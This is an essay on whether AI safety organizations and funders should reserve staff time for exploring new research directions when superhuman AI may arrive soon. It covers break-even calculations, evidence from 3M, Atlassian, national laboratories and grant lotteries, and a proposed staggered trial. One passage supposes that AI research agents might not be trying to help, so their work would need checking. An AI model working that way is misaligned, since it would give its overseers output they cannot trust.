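AI agents could also shorten the exploration itself by writing code and running experiments. The table includes cases where they cut three months of work to half a month. The last column assumes that the exploration starts at the beginning of January 2027.

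| Exploration | Months to find out | Months to recover the cost | Break-even horizon | Earliest deadline at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, full time | 3 | 15 | 18 months | July 2028 |
| One person, one day a week | 15 | 15 | 30 months | July 2029 |
| One of five, and all follow a success | 3 | 3 | 6 months | July 2027 |
| One person, full time, with AI agents | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 months | April 2027 |
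| One day a week, with AI agents | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 months | June 2027 |
| One of five, with AI agents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 month | February 2027 |
| One person, full time, with a 1-in-50 chance of success | 3 | 75 | 78 months | July 2033 |

If the deadline is the end of 2027, a researcher working alone without much help from AI should stick to assigned work. A weekly quota is worse than a full-time block, because at the deadline the researcher would have lost a fifth of the year's work and still be three months short of an answer. The team's exploration would be worthwhile if the deadline fell in the second half of the year. With AI agents doing most of the work, even the weekly quota could be worthwhile by then.

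The horizons range from 1 to 78 months because they depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured for AI safety research. The chance of success matters most. If it is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10, *g* falls to 1.04 and the lone researcher needs 78 months. Art Fry's estimate that 3M needed thousands of raw ideas for each successful business suggests that 1 in 10 is far too high for a first hunch. Atlassian's developers put a third of their projects into products, but few of those features would have tripled anyone's output. A director can still use the formula to work out what chance of success a proposal would need, then ask whether anybody believes it has that chance.

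### Assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation assumes that a month of assigned work is equally valuable whenever someone does it. But work in the first six months might be worth twice as much as later work, perhaps because a company is about to settle how it will test its next system. Exploring would then use up the more valuable months, and the lone researcher's break-even horizon would rise from 18 months to 30. The horizon would instead fall to 12 months if better AI tools doubled everyone's output after six months, whichever direction they worked on, because the months spent exploring would be the less valuable ones.

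It also assumes that the displaced work is of average value. If the organization postpones a project worth half the average, the lone researcher's exploration displaces work worth 1.5 units instead of 3 and breaks even after ten and a half months.

The calculation assumes that after three months the researcher knows for certain whether the direction is good, but real tests miss some good directions. If this one missed half of them, the effective chance of success would be 1 in 20 and the horizon would be 33 months. The result would be the same if the researcher recognized every good direction but the organization adopted only half of them. OpenAI's dispute with Tworek shows that a researcher can believe in a direction without getting the resources to pursue it.

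The last assumption is that nothing counts after the deadline. This is roughly right if the deadline is a catastrophe or an irreversible decision. It is less obviously right if the deadline is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, because that AI could continue whatever work people had begun. Several arguments for exploring on a short timeline amount to rejecting one of these assumptions.

### Salamon on emergencies and poor maps

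Many people in AI safety treat the problem as an emergency and give up rest, hobbies and wide reading to work on it. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, argues that this makes sense only under two conditions. First, the emergency must be short enough that the person can make up afterwards for what they neglected. Skipping sleep may help with a deadline in five hours, but not with one in a year. Second, the person must have a good idea of which actions would solve the problem. For example, someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows that money would solve the problem, and may be right to take a dull job with long hours.

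Salamon thinks AI safety lacks such a map, and that people should therefore preserve general abilities such as scientific knowledge, honest reasoning and experience of finishing projects. In 2022 she would not have been surprised if the period of greatest risk was a couple of years away or more than thirty. Her conclusion depended more on the poor map than on the time left, so a shorter timeline alone does not refute it.

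An organization that understands its field poorly may overestimate the value of its assigned work. If that work yields half a unit a month in the calculation instead of one, a good new direction that yields three units is six times as productive, not three times. With a 1-in-10 chance of success, the lone researcher's break-even horizon falls from 18 months to nine. An organization that doubts its own plan should therefore explore even when time is fairly short.

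But the same ignorance makes good new directions harder to find. If the chance of success falls to 1 in 20, the nine months become 15, and at 1 in 50 they become 33. Ignorance supports exploration only if researchers can recognize a better direction more reliably than the organization could choose its original one. Salamon offers no evidence on this, and describes the essay as a mix of straightforward reasoning and personal opinions that are hard to justify.

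Salamon's advice also covers far more than exploration time. She wants people to keep up friendships, exercise and hobbies, and is most worried about people who exhaust themselves on tasks that don't matter much, such as a random machine-learning internship. A researcher can follow that advice while doing only assigned work during the day. Salamon says that building abilities that take years to develop might pay off on a five-year scale, but those abilities will not help much if the deadline is next year, however poorly the problem is understood.

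Her argument is strongest as a warning about how people choose under pressure. One reviewer of the essay admitted being drawn to emergencies because every move feels forced, which removes the need to weigh alternatives. Managers may feel the same about a full list of assigned projects. March's account of exploitation gives reason to expect this even without an emergency, and a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 makes the next report on the list look even more urgent.

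### Unfinished research and later AI researchers

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that theoretical AI safety research that would take people decades to finish can still be worth starting even if AI timelines are short, because people could ask a capable AI to continue it. The AI would need to know what the problem is and which approaches look promising, and the better people understand a line of research, the more precisely they can direct the AI. Without this early work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nesov's main examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent reasons and chooses.

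With 12 months to go, the lone researcher's exploration takes up 3 units' worth of assigned work and returns 1.8. To make up the difference, later AI researchers would need to gain an average of only 1.2 units, or about five weeks of assigned work, from what each exploration leaves behind. One exploration in ten succeeds, so if the failures leave nothing useful, each success has to leave behind 12 units, a full year of assigned work. An exploration that shows clearly why an approach fails might also save an AI researcher some time, which would lower the amount required from the successes.

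AI agents working as researchers would also increase the number of workers who could follow up a success. If 100 agents, each as productive as a person, took up the new direction, the expected gain would be 20 units a month, and the organization would recover its 3 units in less than a week. The break-even horizon would then be only slightly longer than the three months needed to find out whether the direction was good.

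One commenter on the post accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thought that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten. Deep theory also takes time away from monitoring current systems, testing them or working on policy, so its value should be compared with the value of that work. Assigned work also leaves data, software, tests and other things for later AI researchers to use, so Nesov's argument favours exploration only to the extent that exploration leaves them something better.

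The factor of ten is only a guess, and even if it is correct, it doesn't always remove the case for exploration. In the earlier example, a successful direction would add 2 units a month, or 234 over the rest of a ten-year period. A tenth of that is still 23 units, about twice what a success needs to leave behind when only 12 months remain. For a direction of modest value, a tenth would be too little.

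The same commenter suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on theory want to hear that it remains useful. Another worry was that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas by pointing AI researchers in the wrong direction. Nesov's reasoning applies to any unfinished research, so an organization choosing among directions needs some other reason to think a particular one is promising.

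Another commenter asked who would continue the work. The AI agents best able to do so will probably belong to a few companies, and a company is unlikely to spend computing power on a theory its leaders don't respect. On this view, researchers should put much of their effort into making their direction credible and explaining how it would help.

Others replied that AI companies compete closely and usually sell access to their best models, so outside researchers could use those models on their own agendas without persuading anyone. That works only if the companies keep selling access. Once AI can speed up research substantially, a company may prefer to keep its computing power for its own projects, or may stop selling its best model because customers could misuse it. Even a 90-day gap between a company's internal model and its public one could matter a great deal if progress were fast enough.

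The objection about adoption is more damaging than the one about opportunity cost because it applies to successful explorations as well as failed ones. A safety team inside a leading AI company is best placed to overcome it, since the team might have access to the company's internal agents. A small outside organization would have to rely on public models and its own computing budget. Trust is a problem for both. If the AI agents doing the research are not trying to help, people will have to check the work, and research directions with easily verified results will be much more useful than those only an expert can judge.

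### Waiting until engineering is cheap

If AI will soon do most of the programming, an organization could save labour by postponing projects that are mostly programming. A commenter on Nesov's post gives this advice for research that AI agents will later help carry out.

Suppose the time needed to complete a software project halves every year. A project that would take 12 months if it began today would take about eight and a half months if it began six months from now. It would finish two and a half months later but use three and a half months less labour, and the researcher could spend the first six months on something else. Starting immediately is better if those two and a half months matter, or if the team can switch to the improved tools halfway through.

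The same reasoning applies to exploration. With 24 months left and the original assumptions, a three-month exploration that starts now has an expected gain of 1.2 units. If waiting six months would shorten the exploration to half a month, the expected gain would rise to 3 units despite the delay. If waiting would shorten it only to two months, the expected gain would stay at 1.2 units. Under these assumptions, a six-month wait is worthwhile if it shortens the exploration by more than one month.

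This counts against reserving time now for questions that mainly require building a large piece of software, but much less against questions that need conversations, reading or careful thought about what to measure. Other work can't wait because it requires time to pass. Another commenter gave the example of research on ageing, where AI will be able to do more if people have already spent years collecting data on slow processes. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who wants to know how people's trust in a system changes over a year must start a year before the answer is due.

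Uneven progress in AI supports this distinction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and noted that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The half-month figure in the table is therefore plausible for an exploration that consists of experiments with clear results. Deciding whether a safety test measures the right thing may still take most of the original three months.

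### Which deadline to plan for

An organization rarely has a single deadline in mind. Suppose its leaders think they are equally likely to have 12 months or 60. The lone researcher's exploration would lose 1.2 units in the short case and gain 8.4 in the long one, for an average gain of 3.6 units. Exploration can therefore be worthwhile even with a 50% chance that it won't pay off in time. As long as the deadline always falls after the exploration ends, only the average horizon matters. In this example, a 1-in-8 chance of having 60 months is enough to raise that average to the break-even point of 18 months.

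People who expect superhuman AI in 2027 may therefore have a reason to explore if they also think it could take much longer. But the example assumes that a good direction keeps its advantage for the full five years. If the advantage ended after two years, perhaps because other researchers had caught up or the best questions had been answered, the long case would yield 1.8 units and the average gain would shrink to 0.3.

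The other complication is that work may matter more on some timelines than on others. A common argument for concentrating on short timelines is that the danger is greater and that each person makes more difference, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, disputes the conclusion. It compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

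Longer timelines give people more time to train researchers, understand the problem and use money well. They also affect how good the future would be if people kept control of AI, and therefore how much it is worth to prevent an AI takeover. Two Forethought researchers scored how good that future would be in each scenario by multiplying their estimated probabilities of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and letting those people reflect and cooperate well.

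| Automated AI research by the end of | First researcher's score | Second researcher's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both scored 2035 highest, 29% and 54% above 2027. Someone who wants to prevent an AI takeover should therefore favour the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk at least that much more in it than in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start work immediately probably meet this condition, while funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend a lot of money well in a year. It tentatively recommends planning for 2045 for work on making the future better after a takeover has been avoided.

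The numbers are weak evidence. The two researchers' scores for 2027 differ by a factor of about five, and they say they could have ranked the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider the method more important than the result. The note also came out in January, ten months before the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. That forecast doesn't affect Forethought's comparison of the scenarios, but it makes 2027 look more likely, so that scenario should get more weight in any decision.

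In the even-odds example, exploration stops being worthwhile only if a unit of work in the 12-month case is worth seven times as much as a unit in the 60-month case. Forethought's note gives no reason to expect a ratio that large, although someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from a sudden breakthrough could defend one. If the advantage of a new direction lasts only two years, the required ratio falls to 1.5, which is easy to defend.

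A practical argument for preparing for a short timeline first is that people can still start the slower work if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, but they can't go back and do the urgent work. Forethought replies that postponing some slow work does harm. This is partly true of exploration, because an organization that stops exploring for two years will begin 2029 with no new directions to follow. A delay of a few months does much less harm.

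### Whether ideas or tests are scarce

Exploration time is most useful when an organization lacks good ideas. If it already has more ideas than it can test, more exploration time will only add to the untested ones.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of such a surplus in a survey of 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the biggest question for policymakers as how to validate a coming wave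 of AI-generated ideas.

Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters of checking.

These are scientists' own reports, and Hall notes that the online panels used to recruit them may have included too many frequent AI users. The study also didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though Mihai Codreanu said in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that many seemed worth considering. But plausible hypotheses aren't necessarily important, and a scientist with a backlog of 50 small variations may still badly need a new idea.

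AI safety differs from most of the surveyed fields because many of its experiments run on computers. Codreanu told Gamble that such fields can go from hypothesis to result without a laboratory, although they still need computing power and good data. A safety researcher can sometimes test a prediction overnight if the necessary computers are available, while a biologist may have to breed animals to test one.

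When computing is scarce, a researcher may wait much longer for a result than they spend working on it. Suppose AI agents cut the researcher's part of an exploration to half a month, but the experiments have to wait in a queue and the answer still takes three months. If the researcher does assigned work during the wait, they give up only half a month of that work to explore. With the original odds of success, the exploration breaks even after five and a half months, compared with three if there were no queue and 18 if the researcher did everything personally. A shortage of computing therefore delays exploration, but the researcher still gives up far less assigned work than they would by doing everything personally. The calculation omits the value of other experiments the computers could have run, which could easily exceed the value of the assigned work given up.

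Some tests in AI safety need people, as METR's did when its staff judged the AI-designed evaluations. If AI produces ideas faster than experienced researchers can judge them, they become the bottleneck, and the chance that any given idea is good will probably fall. With half a month of work per idea but a 1-in-50 chance of success, the lone researcher's break-even horizon is 13 months instead of three. Quicker tests make up for much of the fall in quality, but not all of it.

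When ideas are plentiful, the choice of who selects among them also matters more. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked ChatGPT to suggest one. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for help improving or judging it. If researchers everywhere ask similar systems for directions, they may get similar answers, although the study doesn't test this.

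About half of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition in their fields. Incremental projects become more tempting when AI can finish them quickly, and a researcher with a long list of easy questions has less reason to try a hard one. This is one reason to reserve time for exploration even when hypotheses are plentiful. Researchers would use that time mainly to choose a question and test it, and spend less of it thinking up new ones.

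### The case against reserving time

A director who accepts the November forecasts has a good argument for assigning every available hour. AI may surpass human researchers within 13 months. Most new directions fail, and those that succeed need more months before anyone benefits. People already understand the value of some assigned work, such as testing the systems that companies are about to release. If AI becomes much better at research, it will also explore faster than people can, so human exploration now would mostly duplicate what AI could do easily later.

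Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. If they are right, a safety researcher may do more good by spending the next six months explaining the danger to governments than by continuing current research or exploring a new direction.

The estimates that favour exploration also come largely from people who want to explore. A researcher with a new idea is likely to overestimate its chance of success and underestimate how long it will take to test. If the researcher believes the chance is 1 in 10 but it is really 1 in 50, an exploration that seems to need 18 months needs 78, and nobody would discover the mistake in time to correct it.

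The short-timeline argument is strong enough to rule out a general quota of time for slow questions. If an organization of 20 gave everyone one day a week in 2027 to work on separate questions that each need three months of full-time work, it would use 48 of its 240 researcher-months. If the deadline came at the end of the year, it would have no answers, because each person would have had only 2.4 months. The quota would be unjustified even though a few people at 3M once made good use of such time.

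The argument is much weaker against a small amount of exploration whose results many people could use. If one of the 20 explored full time for three months, the organization would use 3 researcher-months, about 1% of the year's total. If all 20 then adopted a successful direction, the break-even horizon would be less than four months at a 1-in-10 chance of success and less than seven at 1 in 50. These figures are too favourable, because a direction that triples the output of 20 people with different specialities is far rarer than one that triples the output of the person who found it. But even if only five people could use the result, a 1-in-10 chance would be enough to justify the exploration if more than six months remained.

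The prospect that AI will soon do the exploring is also a better reason to delay exploration than to abandon it. This argument applies mainly to questions with checkable answers, and people will still have to decide which questions the AI should pursue. METR's results suggest that AI was not yet good at that kind of judgment in November 2026, though it could improve quickly.

The November forecasts are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. If governments or companies imposed the pause that Lifland and colleagues want, researchers might gain several years. An organization that had stopped all exploration by then would have fewer new ideas about how to use the extra time.

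## How a safety organization or funder could reserve time and test the result

An organization that wants to reserve exploration time must decide how to divide it, who gets it, what they may study and who takes up the results. Studies offer some guidance on dividing the time and choosing the people. The other two decisions are mostly a matter of judgment, because nobody has compared the alternatives.

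### What each arrangement would cost

In an organization of 20, a two-week block each quarter takes eight of each person's 52 weeks, or the time of about 3.1 full-time people. A rota that keeps two people away on three-month leaves takes the time of two full-time people and allows eight leaves a year, so each person gets a turn every two and a half years. The table compares these options with a weekly exploration day and a rota that keeps one person away at a time. The last column shows computing costs at $16,000 for each month of full-time exploration, the most that MATS offers technical fellows in its winter 2027 cohort.

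| Arrangement | Full-time people given up | Longest unbroken stretch | Each person's turn | Computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day a week for everyone | 4 | 1 day | Every week | $768,000 |
| Two weeks a quarter for everyone | 3.1 | 2 weeks | Four times a year | $591,000 |
| Two people always away | 2 | 3 months | Every two and a half years | $384,000 |
| One person always away | 1 | 3 months | Every five years | $192,000 |

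The rota of two takes half as much staff time as the weekly day, but if it began in January 2027, only eight of the 20 people would have had a turn by the end of the year. An organization that takes a 2027 deadline seriously should therefore choose the first few people based on the questions they want to explore rather than their seniority.

The rota of one person in an organization of 20 is close to what American national laboratories reserve. They fund research that their own scientists propose by adding a charge to the cost of their other work. According to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 such projects in that fiscal year. This was 4.25% of their cost base, equivalent to 0.85 of a person in an organization of 20. Individual laboratories spent between 0.74% and 5.92% of their cost base.

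Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that this research took 5.9% of its costs in 2018 and yielded about half of its patents. These figures overstate the programme's advantage over assigned work, because Livermore works on nuclear weapons and much of its assigned work would be unlikely to lead to patents even when it is valuable. The laboratories have run the programme for more than 30 years, so a share of about 5% is evidently sustainable, but whether 2% or 10% would produce more is unknown.

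### Who explores, and what they may study

The evidence is strongest for reserving time in blocks rather than one day a week. College breaks led to more ambitious team projects, and Cambridge academics said they couldn't learn a new field in scattered hours. Spreading the time across weekly days also delays the answer, which matters more on a short timeline.

The length of a block is a matter of judgment. A two-week block may be enough for a question that AI agents can help test, if the results are easy to check. Atlassian's *Innovation Week* (2012) reports 12 features and improvements from two innovation weeks, though some were minor. Someone learning an unfamiliar field probably needs three months. An organization could offer short blocks freely and ask people to use one before applying for a long one. Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at LinkedIn, where executives screened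 projects before they entered an incubator and reviewed them again at milestones.

The evidence on whether to give everyone reserved time is weaker. Bell Labs gave its broadest freedom to a minority, but managers who pick the few will tend to reward past success. An alternative is a lottery among acceptable proposals, which Germany's Volkswagen Foundation used in *Experiment!*, a program that funded risky ideas in science and engineering. From 2017, a jury that did not know the applicants' names rejected weak proposals and chose 15 to 20 of the best in each round. The foundation then drew the same number by lot from the acceptable ones.

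DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), from a group that campaigns for fairer research assessment, reports that the two sets of projects had very similar publications, patents and later funding. More early-career researchers and women also won grants. Each round had so few grants that the comparison could have missed a modest difference in quality, and the jury had already removed the worst proposals. The result still suggests that an organization with 12 acceptable proposals and four places would lose little by drawing lots. The applicants who missed out would also provide a fair comparison group.

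Researchers with exploration time need secure jobs, since the threat of termination undid much of the benefit in the lemonade-stand experiment. An organization could extend a short contract by the length of the exploration block. Newcomers should also have an adviser and a list of open problems.

Gilliam describes Bell's approach to choosing subjects as a "long leash, but a narrow fence". A safety organization could fund any question whose answer might change what it or its partners do about a risk from advanced AI. One page should be enough to state the question, explain how the work could fail and name the decision it might change. These bounds rest on judgment, because no study has compared bounded and unbounded exploration in similar organizations.

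### Computing and the decision to adopt a result

Explorers should be able to use a fixed amount of computing without further permission. The dispute at OpenAI is good evidence that researchers can't develop some ideas without computing, but the right amount is a guess. The rota of two could split its $384,000 in half, giving each explorer $8,000 a month and keeping $192,000 for larger tests of promising results. The largest comparison in the earlier example cost $200,000, so the reserve would not quite cover one such comparison a year. An organization that can't afford to follow up expensive ideas should tell applicants so before they start.

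Someone also has to decide whether to use the result. Before each block, the organization could name a person whose assigned work might benefit. Within two weeks of the explorer's report, that person would adopt the result, request a larger test or decline in writing. After a refusal, the explorer could ask one other team leader. Allowing a second request is a judgment based on cases such as the Post-it Note, which needed a sponsor willing to overrule a discouraging test.

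An organization that adopts a tool built during exploration time should also maintain it. Aceso Under Glass reports that 20% time could hurt morale at Atlassian because developers had to give up tools they liked, or colleagues came to depend on tools that were too buggy. If nobody will maintain a tool, the organization should retire it at once and keep only the notes.

### Rules that keep the time from disappearing

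Exploration time turns into overtime unless the organization cuts assigned work. An organization that gives everyone two weeks a quarter should schedule only 11 weeks of assigned work in each 13-week quarter. Before the first block begins, it should name the projects it will postpone. If the director can't name any, staff will probably do the exploring in the evenings. The scheduling problems in Atlassian's trial support this rule.

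People also use protected time to catch up on their regular work. An engineer who commented on the review by Aceso Under Glass said that their company sets aside a week or two every couple of months, and that many engineers there spend it catching up on their main projects. If a whole team pauses its regular work at the same time and cancels its meetings, people will have less to catch up on, but some will still spend the time on maintenance. In Atlassian's *Innovation Week*, an engineer on its security team praises the weeks as a chance to fix annoyances that never become official projects. Such work is useful, but the organization should record it separately from exploration.

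To stop managers from reclaiming the time, the organization could let only the director postpone a block, and only once. The director would have to give a written reason and a new date within three months, then publish the number of postponements each quarter. No study has tested this rule, but staff could see when someone broke it.

Promotion reviewers should also reduce a person's targets for assigned work in proportion to the time away, and judge the exploration by how well the person tested the question. They should not penalize a careful failure, and they should clearly reward a result that colleagues later adopt. The lemonade-stand experiment supports this rule.

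### Duties that cannot lapse

Some assigned work can't wait until a protected block ends. Suppose three people test a company's models before release, and the company moves up a release so that it falls during one tester's block. If the other two can't finish the tests safely, that tester has to stay on the assigned work. The organization should prevent this where possible by training at least two people for every essential duty and letting only one of them take a block at a time. A tester who does have to stay should keep the right to take the block, with the computing reserved for it, within three months.

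The Peace and Security Funders Group's *Sabbatical Policy* (2023) has similar rules for a small nonprofit. Only one employee may be on sabbatical at a time, and each must apply at least five months ahead. A testing team may not know its release dates that early, so it could schedule blocks for the weeks just after a release instead.

The Durfee Foundation's *DIY Sabbatical Guide* (2022) advises leaders to start nothing new in their last month before leaving, have someone reroute their mail, and, if possible, pay a bonus to staff who take on extra duties. Its assurance that "nothing changes much in three months" is poor guidance in a field that moves as fast as AI. Someone returning after three months may need several days to learn new tools and check whether the old plan still makes sense.

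Handing over work to cover a leave takes additional staff time. If each handover takes a week from the person leaving and a week from the person covering, the rota of two loses another 16 person-weeks a year, or 0.3 of a full-time person.

### What funders can do

The quickest step for a funder is to leave part of each grant unassigned. Five percent of a $1 million grant, or $50,000, would support one person for a little over two months at MATS's winter rates for stipends and computing. An employee on an ordinary salary would cost more.

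The national laboratories also apply their charge to outside customers, and the Department of Energy requires them to state the amount in each proposal to another federal agency. A safety organization with several funders could do the same, so that no single funder pays for exploration that benefits them all. The department also reviews every project before work starts. A safety funder could skip this review for small sums and ask only for an annual list of what people tried.

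An unassigned share also avoids the wait for a new grant. Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment*, a Danish programme for unusual research proposals, takes about six months to reach a decision, which would use up half of a 12-month timeline before the work began.

Person-based funding offers more freedom, and the Howard Hughes results are the best evidence for it. A seven-year term makes little sense for a funder that expects very capable AI within two or three years. Such a funder could offer two-year terms and base renewal on the whole record, but nobody knows whether terms that short would have the same effect.

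Funders could also pay for leave. Existing AI safety grants mainly suit people who are changing careers, so a new grant could pay an employer while a researcher explores and then returns. The Center for Effective Philanthropy advises funders of sabbaticals to include money for the staff who cover the work. Terms designed to reward loyalty would work less well for exploration. For example, the Switzer Foundation's *Sabbatical Leave Policy* (2012) requires seven years of service, pays half salary and expects the employee to stay for a year afterwards. Few people at a young organization would qualify, and half pay would favour those with savings. For leave between two jobs, the funder would have to pay the researcher directly.

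### Grants that allow for failure

Funders in other sciences have published terms for small grants that explicitly allow failure. The most thorough results come from the 1000 Ideas programme of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), a public funder of basic research. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings of a consultancy that FWF hired to evaluate the programme.

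| Programme | Largest grant | Longest term | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 Ideas, Austria | €175,000 | 24 months | Anonymous review, then some grants by lot |
| Experiment!, Germany (closed) | €120,000 | 18 months | Anonymous review, then half of grants by lot from 2017 |
| Villum Experiment, Denmark | DKK 2 million | 24 months | Anonymous review |

FWF tries to fund risky ideas without putting careers at risk. Applicants must hold at least a half-time research post that the grant doesn't pay for, and they can't use the money to employ doctoral students, whose careers may depend on a single project. Between 2020 and 2025, the programme funded 107 of 1,135 applications.

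Of 56 grant holders who answered a question about failure, 21% said a major approach or hypothesis had failed. This understates the failure rate because another 45% were still working on their projects, and among those who had finished, about two in five reported a failure. When asked whether their project had produced valuable insights even when the original idea did not work, nearly two-thirds of those to whom the question applied said it had, though people rarely say their own research produced nothing of value.

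The programme also seems to have prompted some exploration that would not otherwise have happened. Almost half of the grant holders said the call had inspired an entirely new idea, and most of the others had an idea they had never submitted for funding. Vingre and colleagues found that winners' later publications combined fields in more unusual ways than those of unsuccessful applicants. Projects also attracted €47.5 million in later funding, almost three times the €16.3 million FWF had spent. That ratio probably overstates the programme's effect, because some of these researchers would have won other grants anyway.

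The terms may also change how researchers feel about their work. In *Fun and less fun funding*, Kjær and Høg (2023) report that scientists with Villum Experiment grants found the conditions less intrusive than those of mainstream grants. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre writes that Austrian applicants felt more comfortable proposing speculative ideas than they did with ordinary grants, though they still had to show that the idea was plausible.

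To learn from failures, a funder has to ask about them. After the evaluation, FWF said it would add questions to project reports about obstacles, negative findings and changes of course, while keeping reporting to a minimum. A safety funder could ask what the researcher expected, what happened, and what others should avoid repeating. It should pay the final instalment if the answers are clear, whether or not the idea worked. Researchers could then publish the useful failures, which might keep other people, or later AI researchers, from repeating them.

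### A trial with start dates drawn by lot

An organization of 20 people, in five teams of four, could test two-week exploration blocks over a year. For the first two months, nobody gets exploration time. The teams then join the scheme in random order, one every two months. Each team takes a block as soon as it joins and another every three months. By the end of the year, the teams have spent 30 team-months with the scheme and 30 without it. They complete 48 individual explorations, which take 96 person-weeks, equivalent to about 1.8 people working full-time for the year.

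Staggered starts let the organization compare teams in the same month, so a new AI model that speeds up everyone's work won't look like a benefit of exploration. They also make the lottery more informative. Five teams can start in 120 different orders, so if the scheme had no effect, the order that made it look most harmful would have only a 1-in-120 chance of being drawn. If the organization instead gave blocks to two teams and none to the other three, there would be only ten possible divisions, and even the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in ten.

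Before the draw, the organization should write down which outcomes it will measure and how. The table assumes that each team has two dated milestones a month and normally meets 80% of them on time, and that annual staff turnover is 15%. For milestones, it uses the usual statistical standard of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Outcome | Data after one year | What the trial could detect |
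|---|---|---|
| Assigned work delayed | 60 milestones with the scheme, 60 without | A fall in on-time work from 80% to about 56% |
| Projects later adopted | 48 explorations | A 1-in-10 success rate as opposed to 1 in 50, with some errors |
| Staff kept | 10 person-years with the scheme, 10 without | Almost nothing |

The trial would miss a moderate delay to assigned work. The 80% milestone rate would have to fall by nearly a third before the organization could be reasonably confident of noticing, and by even more in practice because milestones in the same team tend to slip together. The organization should also list the projects it postponed to make room for exploration, since the milestones won't measure the value of those projects.

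Adoption is easier to judge. The organization could count a project as adopted if a team other than the explorer's makes it part of its assigned work within three months. A rule requiring at least three adopted projects for renewal would have about a 13% chance of wrongly ending a scheme with a 1-in-10 success rate, and about a 7% chance of wrongly renewing one with a 1-in-50 rate. An adopted project may still be worth little, so outside researchers should rate its value without knowing whether it began in exploration time. They should also rate new ideas from teams that have not yet started exploration time, because some good ideas would have appeared without it.

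The trial is too small to show whether exploration time helps keep staff. With 15% annual turnover, there is about a 20% chance that nobody leaves in ten person-years even if the scheme has no effect. A survey asking staff whether they are considering leaving would give earlier warning, but some may understate their interest in leaving because they want the scheme to continue.

The scheme should stop automatically after 12 months, so that a popular scheme doesn't continue indefinitely just because nobody wants to end it. The organization should stop it earlier only for a reason agreed in advance, such as a missed safety test. In month 15, the organization would count adopted projects and restart the blocks only if there were at least three and the outside ratings suggested the projects were worth the work given up.

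If the trial began in January 2027, the final count would come in spring 2028, too late for an organization that expects the decisive period to end in 2027. A funder could get an answer sooner by recruiting ten such organizations. The Research on Research Institute's *The experimental research funder's handbook* argues that funders should run rigorous experiments on their own schemes, and this one would be fairly simple. Half of the 50 teams, chosen at random, would take a two-week block immediately, and the other half would take theirs three months later.

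The first group would complete 100 explorations in two weeks. By the end of the first quarter, the funder could detect a fall in on-time work from 80% to about 66%, and could count adopted projects soon afterwards. The whole trial would take 400 person-weeks from 200 people.

An organization would not learn much about three-month leaves from either trial. With two people away at a time, it would complete only eight leaves a year, and even if each had a 1-in-10 chance of success, there is a 43% chance that all eight would fail. An organization that chooses long leaves will have to rely on its judgment of each question for several years before it can learn much from its own results.
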